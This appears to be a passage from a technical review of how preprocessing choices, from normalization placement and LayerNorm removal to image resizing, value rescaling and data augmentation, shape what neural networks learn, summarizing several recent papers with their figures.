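- Pre-norm, the usual design today: h ← h + F(Norm(h))
- Sandwich norm: h ← h + Norm(F(Norm(h)))

Post-norm rescales the residual stream after every block. Pre-norm rescales only the copy that goes into the block, so large values in the stream can persist across layers. Sandwich norm also does not rescale the stream, but it limits how much any one block can add to it.

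Jha and Reagen (2026), in *NerVE*, compared placements by measuring how many directions the activations inside feed-forward blocks use. Their measure, the participation ratio, is

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance along one principal direction. If 100 directions have equal variance, PR is 100. If one direction has 95% of the variance and another has 5%, PR is only about 1.1.

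In small GPT-2 models trained on Python code with feed-forward blocks 6,144 neurons wide, the typical layer used about 1,822 dimensions under pre-norm and 71 under post-norm. Widening the blocks from 768 to 6,144 neurons raised the pre-norm figure sixfold, while the post-norm figure rose at first and then fell below its starting value.

The differences in performance were much smaller. Researchers usually report a language model's loss as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among ten equally likely tokens. For the standard GPT-2 model, perplexity was 2.71 with pre-norm and 2.83 with post-norm. In a Llama-style model with about 70 million parameters, post-norm did slightly better (33.6 against 34.2), while at 130 million parameters pre-norm did better (26.4 against 26.7). Jha and Reagen don't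 report how much these results vary across random seeds, so the small differences could be due to chance.

In larger models, the placement of normalization layers can affect whether training works at all. At 250 million parameters, a mixture of pre-norm and post-norm beat pure pre-norm, with a perplexity of 24.2 against 24.5. At 1.3 billion parameters, the mixed version collapsed after 7,000 steps and ended with a perplexity of 1,457, while pre-norm reached 21.2. The choice between LayerNorm and RMSNorm mattered less than where the layer was placed.

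### How massive activations form

As a side effect of pre-norm, a few coordinates of the residual stream in the middle layers of many language models take values in the thousands on only a few tokens. These values, called massive activations, are at least hundreds of times larger than ordinary ones, which makes it hard to store activations in few bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, and if those have to cover a range from −3,800 to 3,800, they are about 500 apart, so nearly every ordinary activation rounds to zero.

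In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how activation spikes arise in Llama and Qwen models. The spikes begin in one or two early blocks. In Llama 2 7B, they begin in the fourth of 64 blocks, a feed-forward block. This kind of block multiplies together two weighted sums of the same input. For a few output coordinates, the two sums have nearly the same weights, so the output is roughly a very large constant times the square of the input's component in one direction. This direction is almost the same for all the affected coordinates, so they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.

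The first token in a sequence nearly always triggers massive activations. With no earlier tokens to attend to, it attends only to itself, so each early attention block applies the same linear map to it whatever the rest of the text contains. Training can adjust that map to turn the first token toward the trigger direction. In each of the seven models Sun and colleagues checked, over 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations in first position, but the same tokens rarely did so later in a sequence. Periods and line breaks are the main exceptions, because some early attention heads make them attend mostly to themselves as well.

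Once a massive activation is in the residual stream, it stays there, because pre-norm never rescales the stream and the middle blocks add values hundreds of times smaller. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks cancel it by adding values of about the same size but the opposite sign, so the final layer shows nothing unusual. In Llama 2 7B, the cancellation happens in block 62.

### From massive activations to attention sinks

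The middle blocks receive a normalized copy of the stream, in which a massive activation leaves the other coordinates close to zero. In the four-coordinate example, RMSNorm turns (1, 1, 1, 100) into (0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 2) and (3, −2, 1, 100) into (0.06, −0.04, 0.02, 2), so two quite different vectors become nearly the same. Sun and colleagues found this in Llama 2 7B, where the vectors of tokens with massive activations pointed in almost the same direction after normalization (cosine similarities close to 1).

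Attention heads can use such a constant vector as a default target. A head compares the current token's "query" with the "key" of each available token and converts the results into weights that must add up to 1, so it has to assign the full weight even when no earlier token is useful. Many heads put most of it on the first token, whatever that token is, and researchers call this an attention sink. A token with a massive activation has nearly the same key in every text, so training can easily align a head's queries with it.

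The large values may have a second cause, related to gradients. The sink collects gradients from the many later tokens that attend to it. Normalization also divides gradients by the RMS, so a large activation reduces the gradient that reaches the token. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) tested this effect by setting large coordinates to zero one at a time in a trained model. If gradient size is inversely proportional to RMS, their product should stay constant, and it stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. But removing the largest coordinate changed the RMS by only about 5%, so this was a fairly weak test.

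McClendon and colleagues also found that the random seed determines which coordinates become massive. Three runs of the same 410-million-parameter Pythia model had no coordinates in common among their top three. How large the activations grow depends on weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. In a 51-million-parameter model, their peak size was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the strength of the penalty, so quadrupling λ roughly halved the peak. Without weight decay, the activations never peaked during the experiment.

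### Which design choices matter

Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design at a time to find out what causes massive activations and attention sinks. The table shows some of their results. The sink ratio measures how widespread attention sinks are, and the last column gives the largest activation.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
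| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-norm (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich norm | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich norm, with input normalization only on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Pre-norm with a gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Pre-norm, loss counted only from position 1,024 on | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
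| Pre-norm without weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |

Sandwich norm made the largest activation about seven times smaller but barely changed the sink ratio. Dynamic Tanh replaces normalization with γ·tanh(αx) + β, which squashes each coordinate separately, so one large coordinate cannot shrink the others. It nearly eliminated massive activations, but sinks became more common. A model can therefore develop attention sinks without massive activations, although the two usually occur together in pre-norm models.

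The gated design scales each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, computed from the current token's representation. This gate can silence a head directly, and the model with it developed few attention sinks. Gates that ignored the current representation had much less effect. Sun and colleagues conclude that an attention sink works as a makeshift gate, letting a head contribute little when it has found nothing useful.

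Sinks also depend on which parts of a sequence count toward the loss. Excluding the first 1,024 positions reduced the sink ratio from 46% to 13% and increased the largest activation tenfold, without changing perplexity. Sun and colleagues think sinks mainly help with predictions from short contexts, where they let a head concentrate on nearby words.

The table shows one result per design, with no spread across seeds, so a difference such as 46.0% against 44.7% could easily be noise. The largest activation also varies with ordinary settings such as the learning rate, from 1,447 to 3,818 for rates between 0.000075 and 0.0012. But 92 and 153 are far below that range, so changes to the normalization layers can greatly alter a model's internal activations while barely changing its perplexity.

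### Are the outliers doing something useful?

Sun and colleagues regard massive activations as an unnecessary by-product of pre-norm. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that outliers are necessary because they let a model control the size of everything else.

In the four-coordinate example, if the large coordinate falls from 100 to 50, RMSNorm's output changes from (0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 2) to about (0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 2). The other three coordinates double, while the large one barely changes. A model can therefore scale all the other coordinates up or down by adjusting the large one.

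The learned scales γ fit this explanation. In one model with 24.6 billion parameters, coordinate 304 had large values on nearly every token, but its γ fell as low as 0.004, while most of the others stayed near 1. The model built up a large value and then almost erased it right after normalization. We would expect this if the coordinate mainly serves to set the scale, but not if it carries information for the next block. Qiu and colleagues call these coordinates residual sinks. Unlike massive activations, which appear on a few tokens, residual sinks appear on most.

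Qiu and colleagues then tried to suppress the outliers in models with 2 billion parameters. When they capped activations at 100, training failed. With a cap of 1,000, training finished with a loss of 1.970, compared with 1.964 for the baseline. When they added gates to the attention blocks, even a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. Finally, they added a small gate after each normalization layer to give the model another way to rescale its activations. The largest activation fell from about 2,800 to 430, and the loss improved slightly, from 1.957 to 1.951. So the model seems to need some way to rescale its activations, but it doesn't need outliers to do it.

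Like Sun and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues found that gates can replace outliers without hurting performance. But the two groups got different results with Dynamic Tanh. It worked as well as normalization for Sun and colleagues, while for Qiu and colleagues it raised the loss from 1.964 to 2.216, increasing perplexity by about 29%.

The learning rate may explain the conflict. Qiu and colleagues trained their baseline at a rate of 0.0043, but plain Dynamic Tanh failed at 0.001 and worked only at 0.0005. Sun and colleagues trained all their designs at about 0.0003, where Dynamic Tanh may be stable and normalization has less of an advantage. Neither study tested this explanation directly, and their models also differed in size and data. If it is right, whether normalization matters depends partly on the learning rate.

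### Taking LayerNorm out of a trained model

A model that needs normalization during training may not need it afterwards. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed every LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced each token's standard deviation in the formula with a fixed average, which leaves a linear operation. Doing this everywhere at once ruined the model, so they replaced one layer at a time and fine-tuned after each replacement. They also penalized differences in standard deviation between tokens.

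Removing LayerNorm took 300 to 800 training steps, depending on the size of the model. Without it, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) had a final loss of 2.505 on web text, compared with 2.480 for a control that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm. Its perplexity was therefore roughly 2.6% higher. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap.

The altered GPT-2 XL did far worse on the Pile, a more varied collection of text, where its average loss was 130, against 2.4 for the original. The median loss was almost normal, at 1.09 against 1.01, so a very small number of samples caused nearly all the damage. When Baroni and colleagues excluded sequences containing tokens that never occur in the web text, such as certain control characters, the gap fell back to 0.03. LayerNorm seems to protect the model on rare inputs that an ordinary validation set doesn't contain.

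Training without normalization from the start hurts a model much more. In Jha and Reagen's GPT-2 models, it raised perplexity from 2.71 to 3.22 when the activation function, the simple nonlinear function inside each feed-forward block, was GELU, a smooth function. With ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, perplexity rose only from 2.77 to 2.99. GELU was better with normalization but worse without it, so the result of testing one pipeline choice may not hold after another changes. Normalization seems to matter more for how a model reaches a good solution than for what the finished model can compute, which is a form of path dependence.

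### What removal changed inside the model

Removing LayerNorm changed the model's internal activations more than one would expect from the loss. In GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's vector normally grows to about 3,600. Without LayerNorm, it stayed between about 300 and 500, similar to the lengths for other tokens. Attention sinks became less common but persisted. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 55.3% to 45.3%. The persistence of sinks agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that they can exist without massive activations.

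The models without LayerNorm were also too confident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. GPT-2 has a few "confidence neurons" in its last feed-forward block, which affect the scores of all possible next tokens about equally. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the probabilities, so these neurons have almost no direct effect. But they write large values into the residual stream, and the final LayerNorm then shrinks everything else, which makes the model less certain. Baroni and colleagues found that disabling these neurons raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. This is an example of the useful rescaling that Qiu and colleagues describe, although Baroni and colleagues suspect that losing the neurons' effect does not explain all of the overconfidence.

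LayerNorm also complicates interpretability, the study of how a network computes its answers. Direct logit attribution, a common method, estimates how much a single component, such as an attention head, contributes directly to the final scores. It treats the final normalization as a fixed scale to keep the calculation simple. Suppose a component has added 99 to the last coordinate of a vector, making it (1, 1, 1, 100). If RMSNorm's scale is held fixed, removing the component seems to leave the other three coordinates at about 0.02, but the scale actually changes too, and they rise to 1.

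In GPT-2 Small, this shortcut was off by an average of 49% of the true effect. Without LayerNorm, the last step is linear, so the error was exactly zero.

Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate, although many researchers had blamed LayerNorm for the method's errors. In activation patching, researchers copy an activation from one prompt's run into another's and measure how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates that change with less computation by using the gradient, which assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation. Baroni and colleagues tested both methods on 480 prompts and found the estimates about equally inaccurate with and without LayerNorm, so most of the error probably comes from the transformer's other nonlinear parts.

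## Resizing and rescaling inputs

Many image networks take inputs of one fixed size, but photographs vary in size, so most pipelines resize them. Researchers can study how resizing all the training images in a particular way affects what a network learns, or how a finished network responds to images resized differently. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on finished networks, because they need no retraining and so take much less computation.

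### Aliasing and smoothing filters

Shrinking an image, or downsampling, replaces many pixels with fewer. Suppose a row of pixels alternates between black and white (0, 255, 0, 255, ...). If we halve the row by keeping every second pixel, we get solid black if we start with the first pixel and solid white if we start with the second. Averaging each pair instead gives 127.5, a mid-gray, which is how fine stripes look from a distance.

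The solid black and solid white rows are examples of aliasing, in which detail too fine for the new grid turns into a coarse pattern that was never in the scene. To prevent it, a program has to smooth away the fine detail before discarding pixels. Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, breaks ordinary resizing into four steps:

1. Find the point in the old image where each new pixel is centered.
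2. Collect the old pixels around that point.
3. Give each one a weight that depends on its distance from the point.
4. Add up the weighted values.

The filter is the rule that sets the weights. A box filter weights every pixel in its window equally. In a bilinear filter, the weights decrease linearly with distance, while the weights in bicubic and Lanczos filters follow more complicated curves.

The filter also has to widen as the image shrinks more. For example, a bilinear filter might reduce a row of pixels that repeats 0, 255, 255, 0 to a quarter of its length. If the filter's width is fixed, it covers only one old pixel on each side of the new center, so it averages the two middle values and returns solid white. If the filter is four times as wide, it covers eight old pixels and returns 127.5.

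*On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) found that the Python library PIL automatically widened its filters when shrinking an image, while OpenCV, PyTorch and TensorFlow did not do so by default. "Bilinear resizing" could therefore mean two different operations. Without the wider filter, bilinear resizing uses only 4 of every 64 pixels when it shrinks an image eightfold in each direction.

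The disagreement affected a standard score for image generators, the Fréchet Inception Distance. To compute it, researchers run real and generated images through a trained classifier and compare the mean and covariance of the two sets of activations. The classifier takes images 299 pixels wide, so they have to resize both sets first. Parmar and colleagues found that the common PyTorch and TensorFlow versions of the score introduced aliasing and produced different activations for the same image. Two research groups could therefore get different scores for the same generator.

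Resizing can affect training as well as finished networks. Researchers often shrink the training images, for example from 1,024 to 256 pixels, and the resizing method changes the images that the generator learns to imitate. Parmar and colleagues found a similar problem with JPEG compression. If the training images had been compressed, compressing the generator's output could improve its score without improving the generator.

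Even with smoothing, the result depends on how many times an image has been resized. Shocher shows that, with common methods, halving an image twice does not generally give the same pixels as reducing it to a quarter once. In a row of pixels, a single fourfold reduction with a widened bilinear filter computes each new pixel from eight old ones, and the middle two each get 7/32 of the weight. Two twofold reductions use ten old pixels, and the middle two each get 6/32. So if someone has already shrunk a dataset once to save storage, knowing its final size is not enough to reproduce its pixels.

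### Different images that become identical

Shrinking images by averaging neighboring pixels can make two different images identical, and no later step can recover the difference. For example, the pixels 100 and 110 average to 105, and so do 105 and 105.

Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, constructed pairs of different images that become identical after preprocessing by the code of several vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In one pair, a math diagram had three marks in one version and two in the other, but after the software halved the images, the two arrays of numbers matched bit for bit. They ran 18 pairs through two finished models, and both images in each pair always got exactly the same score.

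Such exact matches are probably rare in practice. The construction worked for 17 of 20 preprocessing settings, all of which shrank the image by a whole-number factor, and the size of a natural image is seldom an exact multiple of the target size. When Cakiroglu and colleagues tried it on 200 benchmark images they had resized to fit, they got 48 pairs, and the marks were clearly legible in only eight.

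### Stretching and padding

A network with a square input also needs a way to handle images that are not square. Suppose a photograph is 800 pixels wide and 400 high, and the network takes 224 by 224. Direct resizing squeezes the width twice as much as the height, so a circle becomes an ellipse twice as tall as it is wide. Padding, also called letterboxing, shrinks the photograph to 224 by 112 and fills the rest with blank strips. This keeps the shapes right but wastes half of the input. Cropping to the central square keeps the shapes and the resolution but loses the sides.

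In *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026) measured how much this choice affects a trained network. They trained a small network five times to outline fetal heads in hospital ultrasound images, which are wider than they are tall. They then applied the five networks to 18 images from a cheap handheld probe, which are taller than they are wide. Direct resizing squashed the heads more than twofold along one axis. Before measuring each head, they mapped the network's outline back to the original image, so the squashing could affect the measurement only by changing where the network drew the outline.

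| Preprocessing of handheld images | Mean difference from hospital record | Standard deviation across the five networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct resizing | 49.45 mm | 12.03 mm |
| Padding | 16.59 mm | 0.57 mm |
| Padding to find the head, then a closer crop | 16.12 mm | 0.62 mm |

The average head circumference was 312 mm, so direct resizing caused an error of about 16% and made every head measure too small. On hospital images, the same networks were off by only 2.34 mm. Padding therefore removed about 70% of the extra error. Gao and colleagues attribute only about a third of the gap to preprocessing, which doesn't match their figures in millimeters. Part of the remaining error comes from the hospital record, which differed by an average of 10.44 mm from a person's tracing of the same handheld image.

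The spread between networks is an example of underspecification. All five had the same architecture and training data, and their errors on hospital images varied by only 0.43 mm. But nothing in that data resembled the squashed heads, so training had not made the networks agree on them.

Distortion may do much less harm if the network trains on distorted images. *OPTED* (2026), which describes a dataset for detecting the eye disease trachoma, cites an earlier study in which images resized directly to a square gave better results than images that kept their proportions. The eyelid crops in the dataset are about three times as wide as tall, so making them square distorts them considerably. But the classifier was pretrained on square images, which may have given the square format an advantage.

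### Training at one apparent size and testing at another

Two pipelines can produce images with the same number of pixels but show objects at different sizes. Many image classifiers train on random crops enlarged to fill the input. *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) gives typical settings, in which the crop covers 8% to 100% of the image (54% on average). In testing, the pipeline keeps a central square with 87.5% of the image's width and height. For a square image, a training crop of average size magnifies objects by 1/√0.54 ≈ 1.36, and the test crop magnifies them by 1/0.875 ≈ 1.14. Objects therefore look about 19% larger in training than in testing.

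*Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019) addressed this mismatch by testing at a different resolution and briefly retraining only the final classifier and the batch normalization layers. The batch normalization layers need updating because their saved averages were computed with objects at the training size. In one comparison, retraining both parts on images prepared as in testing gave 73.0% accuracy at the highest test resolution, compared with 71.7% when only the classifier was retrained on images prepared as in training. The best accuracy at any resolution was 77.1% in both cases, so most of the benefit came at resolutions far from the best one.

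A follow-up with the same main title, *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2020), applied the correction to the EfficientNet family of classifiers. For the smallest one, it raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.5 percentage points over an earlier version that had trained on 300 million extra unlabeled images. Both papers show that a small amount of retraining can recover much of the accuracy a finished network loses when image size changes.

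### Blurring and human-like errors

Shrinking an image and enlarging it again removes fine detail and keeps broad shapes. Engineers call this low-pass filtering because only low spatial frequencies (gradual changes across the image) get through. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) found in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that this side effect of resizing may explain a result that researchers had attributed to a model's training objective.

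Researchers adapted Imagen, an image generator, to classify pictures, and its mistakes resembled people's more closely than those of any previous model on two measures, error consistency and shape bias. Error consistency is Cohen's κ between the model and a person, computed on whether each got an image right. Shape bias is measured on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. It is the share of answers that match the shape, among answers that match either the shape or the texture. Earlier researchers suggested that learning to generate images, or the noise used in that training, had made Imagen more human-like. But Imagen's pipeline also shrank each picture to 64 by 64 pixels.

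Wolff and colleagues took OpenCLIP, a finished model trained to match images with captions, and changed only its test images.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, normal images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 and enlarged again | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
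| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |

Either change alone gave OpenCLIP a higher error consistency than Imagen. Most of the other models tested also improved, but error consistency fell again with too much blur.

Wolff and colleagues think blurring works because it resembles human vision. The people in the benchmark saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, and at such short exposures the eye and early visual system filter out much of the fine detail. A filter based on measurements of human vision gave an error consistency of 0.365, about the same as the best blur.

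Blurring also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to exactly the human level. Part of the gain in error consistency may come from this match, because two observers cannot make all the same mistakes if one makes more of them. The experiment shows that resizing can produce Imagen's level of error consistency, but nobody retrained Imagen at full resolution to see whether its objective also contributed.

Wolff and colleagues cite work in which networks trained on blurred images had slightly higher error consistency with people than ordinary networks did, but stayed well below 0.2. The consistency may stay low because a network trained on blur learns to cope with it, and so stops making the mistakes that people make.

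### Vision-language models at different resolutions

Vision-language models divide an image into small patches and turn them into visual tokens, which a language model processes along with the question. Resizing changes how many tokens an object covers and where the boundaries between patches fall. In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) tested trained models on 1,000 questions. They resized each image without changing the information in it, either by enlarging it up to six times or by placing it unchanged on a larger white canvas. The table shows how many of the originally correct answers stayed correct, averaged over the sizes.

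| Model | Image enlarged | Canvas extended in both directions | Canvas extended in one direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87% | 87% | 86% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68% | 87% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 78% | 72% | 57% |
| Pixtral 12B | 89% | 71% | 52% |

Pixtral handled enlargement best and a long, thin canvas worst. Extending the canvas in one direction did more harm than extending it in both, even though it added fewer blank tokens, so the number of blank tokens cannot explain the difference. Schild and de Melo think the unusual aspect ratio disrupts the position codes that mark where each patch lies.

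Wrong answers were unstable too. Llama 3.2 got about half of the original questions wrong, but only 11.4% were wrong in every version. Schild and de Melo conclude that most of the model's errors do not mean it was unable to answer the question. That may overstate the model's ability, since a model that guesses on multiple-choice questions will guess right if it gets enough tries.

Resizing inputs still affects accuracy in recent models. *ResVision* (2026), by the AllSpark Team, estimates how much fine detail an image contains and enlarges or shrinks the image accordingly, without retraining the model. Average accuracy on 29 benchmarks rose from 71.96% to 74.72% for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from 75.66% to 77.30% for Kimi-K3, and from 68.40% to 70.02% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

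Enlarging an image adds no information, so the gain must come from making existing information easier to use. In one test, the AllSpark Team placed between 6 and 20 objects in a strip ten visual tokens wide. Qwen3.8 counted them correctly at least 93% of the time when there was fewer than one object per token, but never when there was more than one. A linear probe on the visual tokens still recovered every count, so the information had survived preprocessing and the image encoder, but the language model could not use it.

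### Traces of resizing in the representation

Many image classifiers encode how their input was resized, even though this information has no obvious use for classification. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the activations of 47 trained image networks. Probes on some networks could tell which of three amounts of resizing had been applied over 80% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Distinguishing four interpolation methods was harder, but probes on the best networks still scored well above the 25% expected by chance.

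Ramos and colleagues also tested whether these traces affect what a network recognizes. They classified each image by finding its nearest neighbors in the representation, and varied whether images of the same category had gone through the same processing. The amount of resizing changed some networks' accuracy, but the interpolation method mostly had no significant effect.

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) investigated why networks learn these traces. They suspected that processing often correlates with content, because pictures of similar things tend to come from similar sources. In their main experiment, they assigned each ImageNet category one of 22 JPEG compression settings. They then trained ResNet-50 models on versions of the dataset in which between 0% and 100% of images had their category's setting and the rest had a random one.

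When the JPEG setting was not correlated with the image categories, a probe could barely recover it from the trained network. Stronger correlations made the setting easier to recover, and strong ones reduced accuracy on ordinary test images. The same networks also became better at representing the amount of resizing, although resizing was not correlated with the categories. In a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, traces of processing were clearest in the middle layers and faded in later ones, but in a network trained with strong JPEG correlations, traces of both compression and resizing persisted through the final layers. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to rely on low-level traces in general. Although they did not test it, a dataset that combined sources resized by different software could plausibly have the same effect.

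### Rescaling the values

Pipelines resize images and rescale their pixel values. If someone forgets to divide by 255 before normalizing an image for PyTorch's pretrained ResNet-50, a red value of 255 enters the network as (255 − 0.485)/0.229 ≈ 1,111 instead of 2.25.

A network trained on the larger values from the start can in principle learn the same function. Suppose the first layer computes w·x and we multiply every input by c. Dividing w by c restores the original output. But c multiplies both the gradient for w and the effect of a change in w on the output, so one training step moves the output c² times as far, or about 65,000 times for c = 255. Unless a normalization layer cancels the difference, a learning rate chosen for one scale won't work at the other.

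PyTorch subtracts the same mean from every image, so a brightened photograph still enters the network brighter than the original. Other pipelines normalize each input by its own statistics, which removes such differences. In *Attributing Preprocessing Invariance in Spectral Foundation Models*, Wei and Wu (2026) examine how this kind of normalization affects what models of Raman spectra learn. These spectra record how strongly a substance scatters laser light at different shifts in wavelength. Laboratories clean up their spectra in different ways, so a useful model should give similar results whichever method a laboratory used.

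Their main model first subtracts each spectrum's median and divides by a measure of its spread. This removes the effect of any change of the form ax + b with a above 0. For example, doubling the spectrum (1, 2, 4) and adding 3 gives (5, 7, 11). Subtracting the medians leaves (−1, 0, 2) and (−2, 0, 4), and the second has twice the spread, so the two are identical after division. If R is the normalization and g is the encoder (the part of the model that learns), then R(ax + b) = R(x), so g(R(ax + b)) = g(R(x)) whatever g has learned. Even an untrained encoder therefore passes a test of robustness to such changes.

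Wei and Wu therefore compared the trained encoder with its own normalization step. Across six datasets and six preprocessing methods, they trained a probe on spectra prepared one way and tested it on spectra prepared another way. Normalization alone raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points over raw spectra, to 52.0%. Adding the encoder, which had trained on 815,000 spectra, gave 50.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the encoder's effect runs from −4.6 to +3.3 points, so a small benefit is still possible. The encoder had learned something from training, since it beat an untrained copy by 5.4 points on the changes that normalization does not remove.

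Wei and Wu ran a controlled experiment to test when an encoder learns to ignore a change. They trained five pairs of small transformers with matching seeds to fill in hidden parts of spectra, randomly rescaling and shifting each spectrum during training. In each pair, one network received this variation before the normalization step, which erased it, and the other received it afterwards, so it reached the encoder.

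To test what each encoder had learned, the researchers applied the same kind of change after normalization and measured how far the representation moved, as a fraction of its length. This relative feature distance started at 0.334 in both conditions. It fell to 0.041 when the variation had reached the encoder during training, but ended at 0.336 when normalization had erased the variation. Training loss fell smoothly in both cases, so the loss curve did not show that half of the networks had learned nothing about the change. A training recipe that listed "random rescaling and shifting" would describe both conditions, even though the order of two preprocessing steps determined what the encoder learned.

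These were two-layer networks trained for only 300 steps, but the argument about erased variation doesn't depend on network size. The main model has the same flaw. Its training randomly changed the scale and offset of the inputs, but its normalization step removed almost all of that variation before the inputs reached the encoder.

However, a smaller relative feature distance does not guarantee better results. Two of the preprocessing methods replace a spectrum with its slope, one crudely and one with smoothing. The main model's encoder reduced the distance between their representations from 0.163 to 0.054, but a probe trained on the smoothed version and tested on the crude one scored only 56.1%, compared with 77.8% for normalization alone. Wei and Wu suggest that the low score may come from how the model cuts spectra into tokens. The model summarizes each piece partly by its mean, and taking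 the slope brings that mean close to zero.

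## Data augmentation

Data augmentation means training a network on altered copies of its examples, such as cropped, mirrored, recolored or noisy images, or paraphrased texts. Developers use it because it usually raises accuracy on new examples. Many types and strengths of augmentation give almost the same accuracy, so accuracy often doesn't determine which one a developer picks.

### What the usual account leaves out

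The usual account is that augmentation teaches a network to ignore the alterations made to its training images. If a network has to label both a photograph and a rotated copy of it "dog", training can make their representations more similar, until all altered copies of the image have the same representation. This can be written as f(T(x)) = f(x), where x is the image, f is the network's representation and T is the alteration.

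He and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain how the network arranges unaltered images relative to each other. Suppose a network puts every copy of one image at one point and every copy of another image at a second point. Each image's copies would still coincide if we moved the two points closer together or farther apart. Some augmentations, such as heavy noise, also produce images unlike any the network will process in use. Learning to ignore the noise could change how the network represents clean photographs in ways that the usual account doesn't predict.

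### How augmentation moves a representation

To measure these changes, He and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different augmentations and used shape distance to compare their hidden activations on the same 10,000 unaltered test images. Most of the results come from ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, but they repeated some experiments with two other convolutional networks and a small vision transformer. In the main comparison, they applied eight augmentations one at a time, each at four strengths.

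| Augmentation | Weakest to strongest setting |
| --- | --- |
| Rotation | Up to 4° to up to 24° |
| Shear (slanting the image) | Up to 4° to up to 24° |
| Color jitter | 0.1 to 0.4 for brightness, contrast and saturation |
| Conversion to grayscale | 3% to 10% of images |
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 5% to 20% of pixels |
| Random crop | Scale of 0.9 down to 0.6 |
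| Cutout (blanking out a square) | 2 to 8 pixels wide |

Networks trained with stronger augmentation had representations of the clean images that were steadily further from those of a network trained without augmentation. Networks trained at neighboring strengths had neighboring representations, which formed an ordered path. This order appeared only when the distance measure allowed for rotations, even though all the networks had started from the same initial weights.

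He and colleagues could even predict the strength of an augmentation from a network's activations on clean images. They fitted a linear regression to the activations of all the networks but one, then used it to predict the setting used to train the one left out. The predictions were close to the true values for the level of Gaussian noise and the size of a noisy patch. Since the test images contained no noise, training on noise must have systematically changed how the networks represent ordinary pictures.

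They also compared these changes with the effect of a new seed. For this they used patch noise, which adds noise of standard deviation s inside a square and leaves the rest of the image alone. They trained ResNet-18 and the vision transformer from three seeds and calculated two averages:

- D_aug, the distance between a network trained without noise and one trained with it from the same seed
- D_seed, the distance between two networks trained with the same noise setting from different seeds

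With weak noise, D_aug and D_seed were similar, which fits the butterfly effect described earlier. D_aug became clearly larger than D_seed at about s = 0.2. Below that level, we can't tell from the size of the change alone whether noise or chance caused it. The direction of the change may still help, because the paths looked similar for all three seeds.

The threshold of 0.2 comes from patches 12 and 24 pixels wide, on images 32 pixels wide. It doesn't show whether the augmentations in the table, including whole-image noise of only 0.01 to 0.04, changed the representation more than a new random seed would.

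Different augmentations moved the representation in different directions. He and colleagues measured the angle between each pair of paths at their shared starting point, the network trained without augmentation. The average angles ranged from about 60 to 81 degrees. Related augmentations, such as the two kinds of noise, tended somewhat to cluster. The space of possible shapes has about a million dimensions, and two random directions in such a space are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. They therefore suggest that the smaller angles could reflect real similarity between augmentations.

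But 90 degrees may be the wrong baseline. If three training runs differ only by chance, they should all be about equally far from each other, forming a roughly equilateral triangle with angles of about 60 degrees. Two augmentations with nothing in common could therefore produce angles well below 90 degrees because both paths start from the same run. Measuring the angles between runs that differ only in their seeds would help establish the right baseline.

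When He and colleagues averaged the predictions of networks trained with two different augmentations, accuracy tended to improve more for pairs with wider angles between their paths. This suggests that when two networks' representations had moved in more different directions, their mistakes overlapped less.

### Texture and shape

Shape distance measures how much a representation has changed, but not which features the network now relies on. The shape-bias test described in the previous section, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2019, measures whether a network relies more on shape or texture. It uses cue-conflict images, such as a knife with the skin of an elephant. People usually answer "knife", while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet usually answer "elephant".

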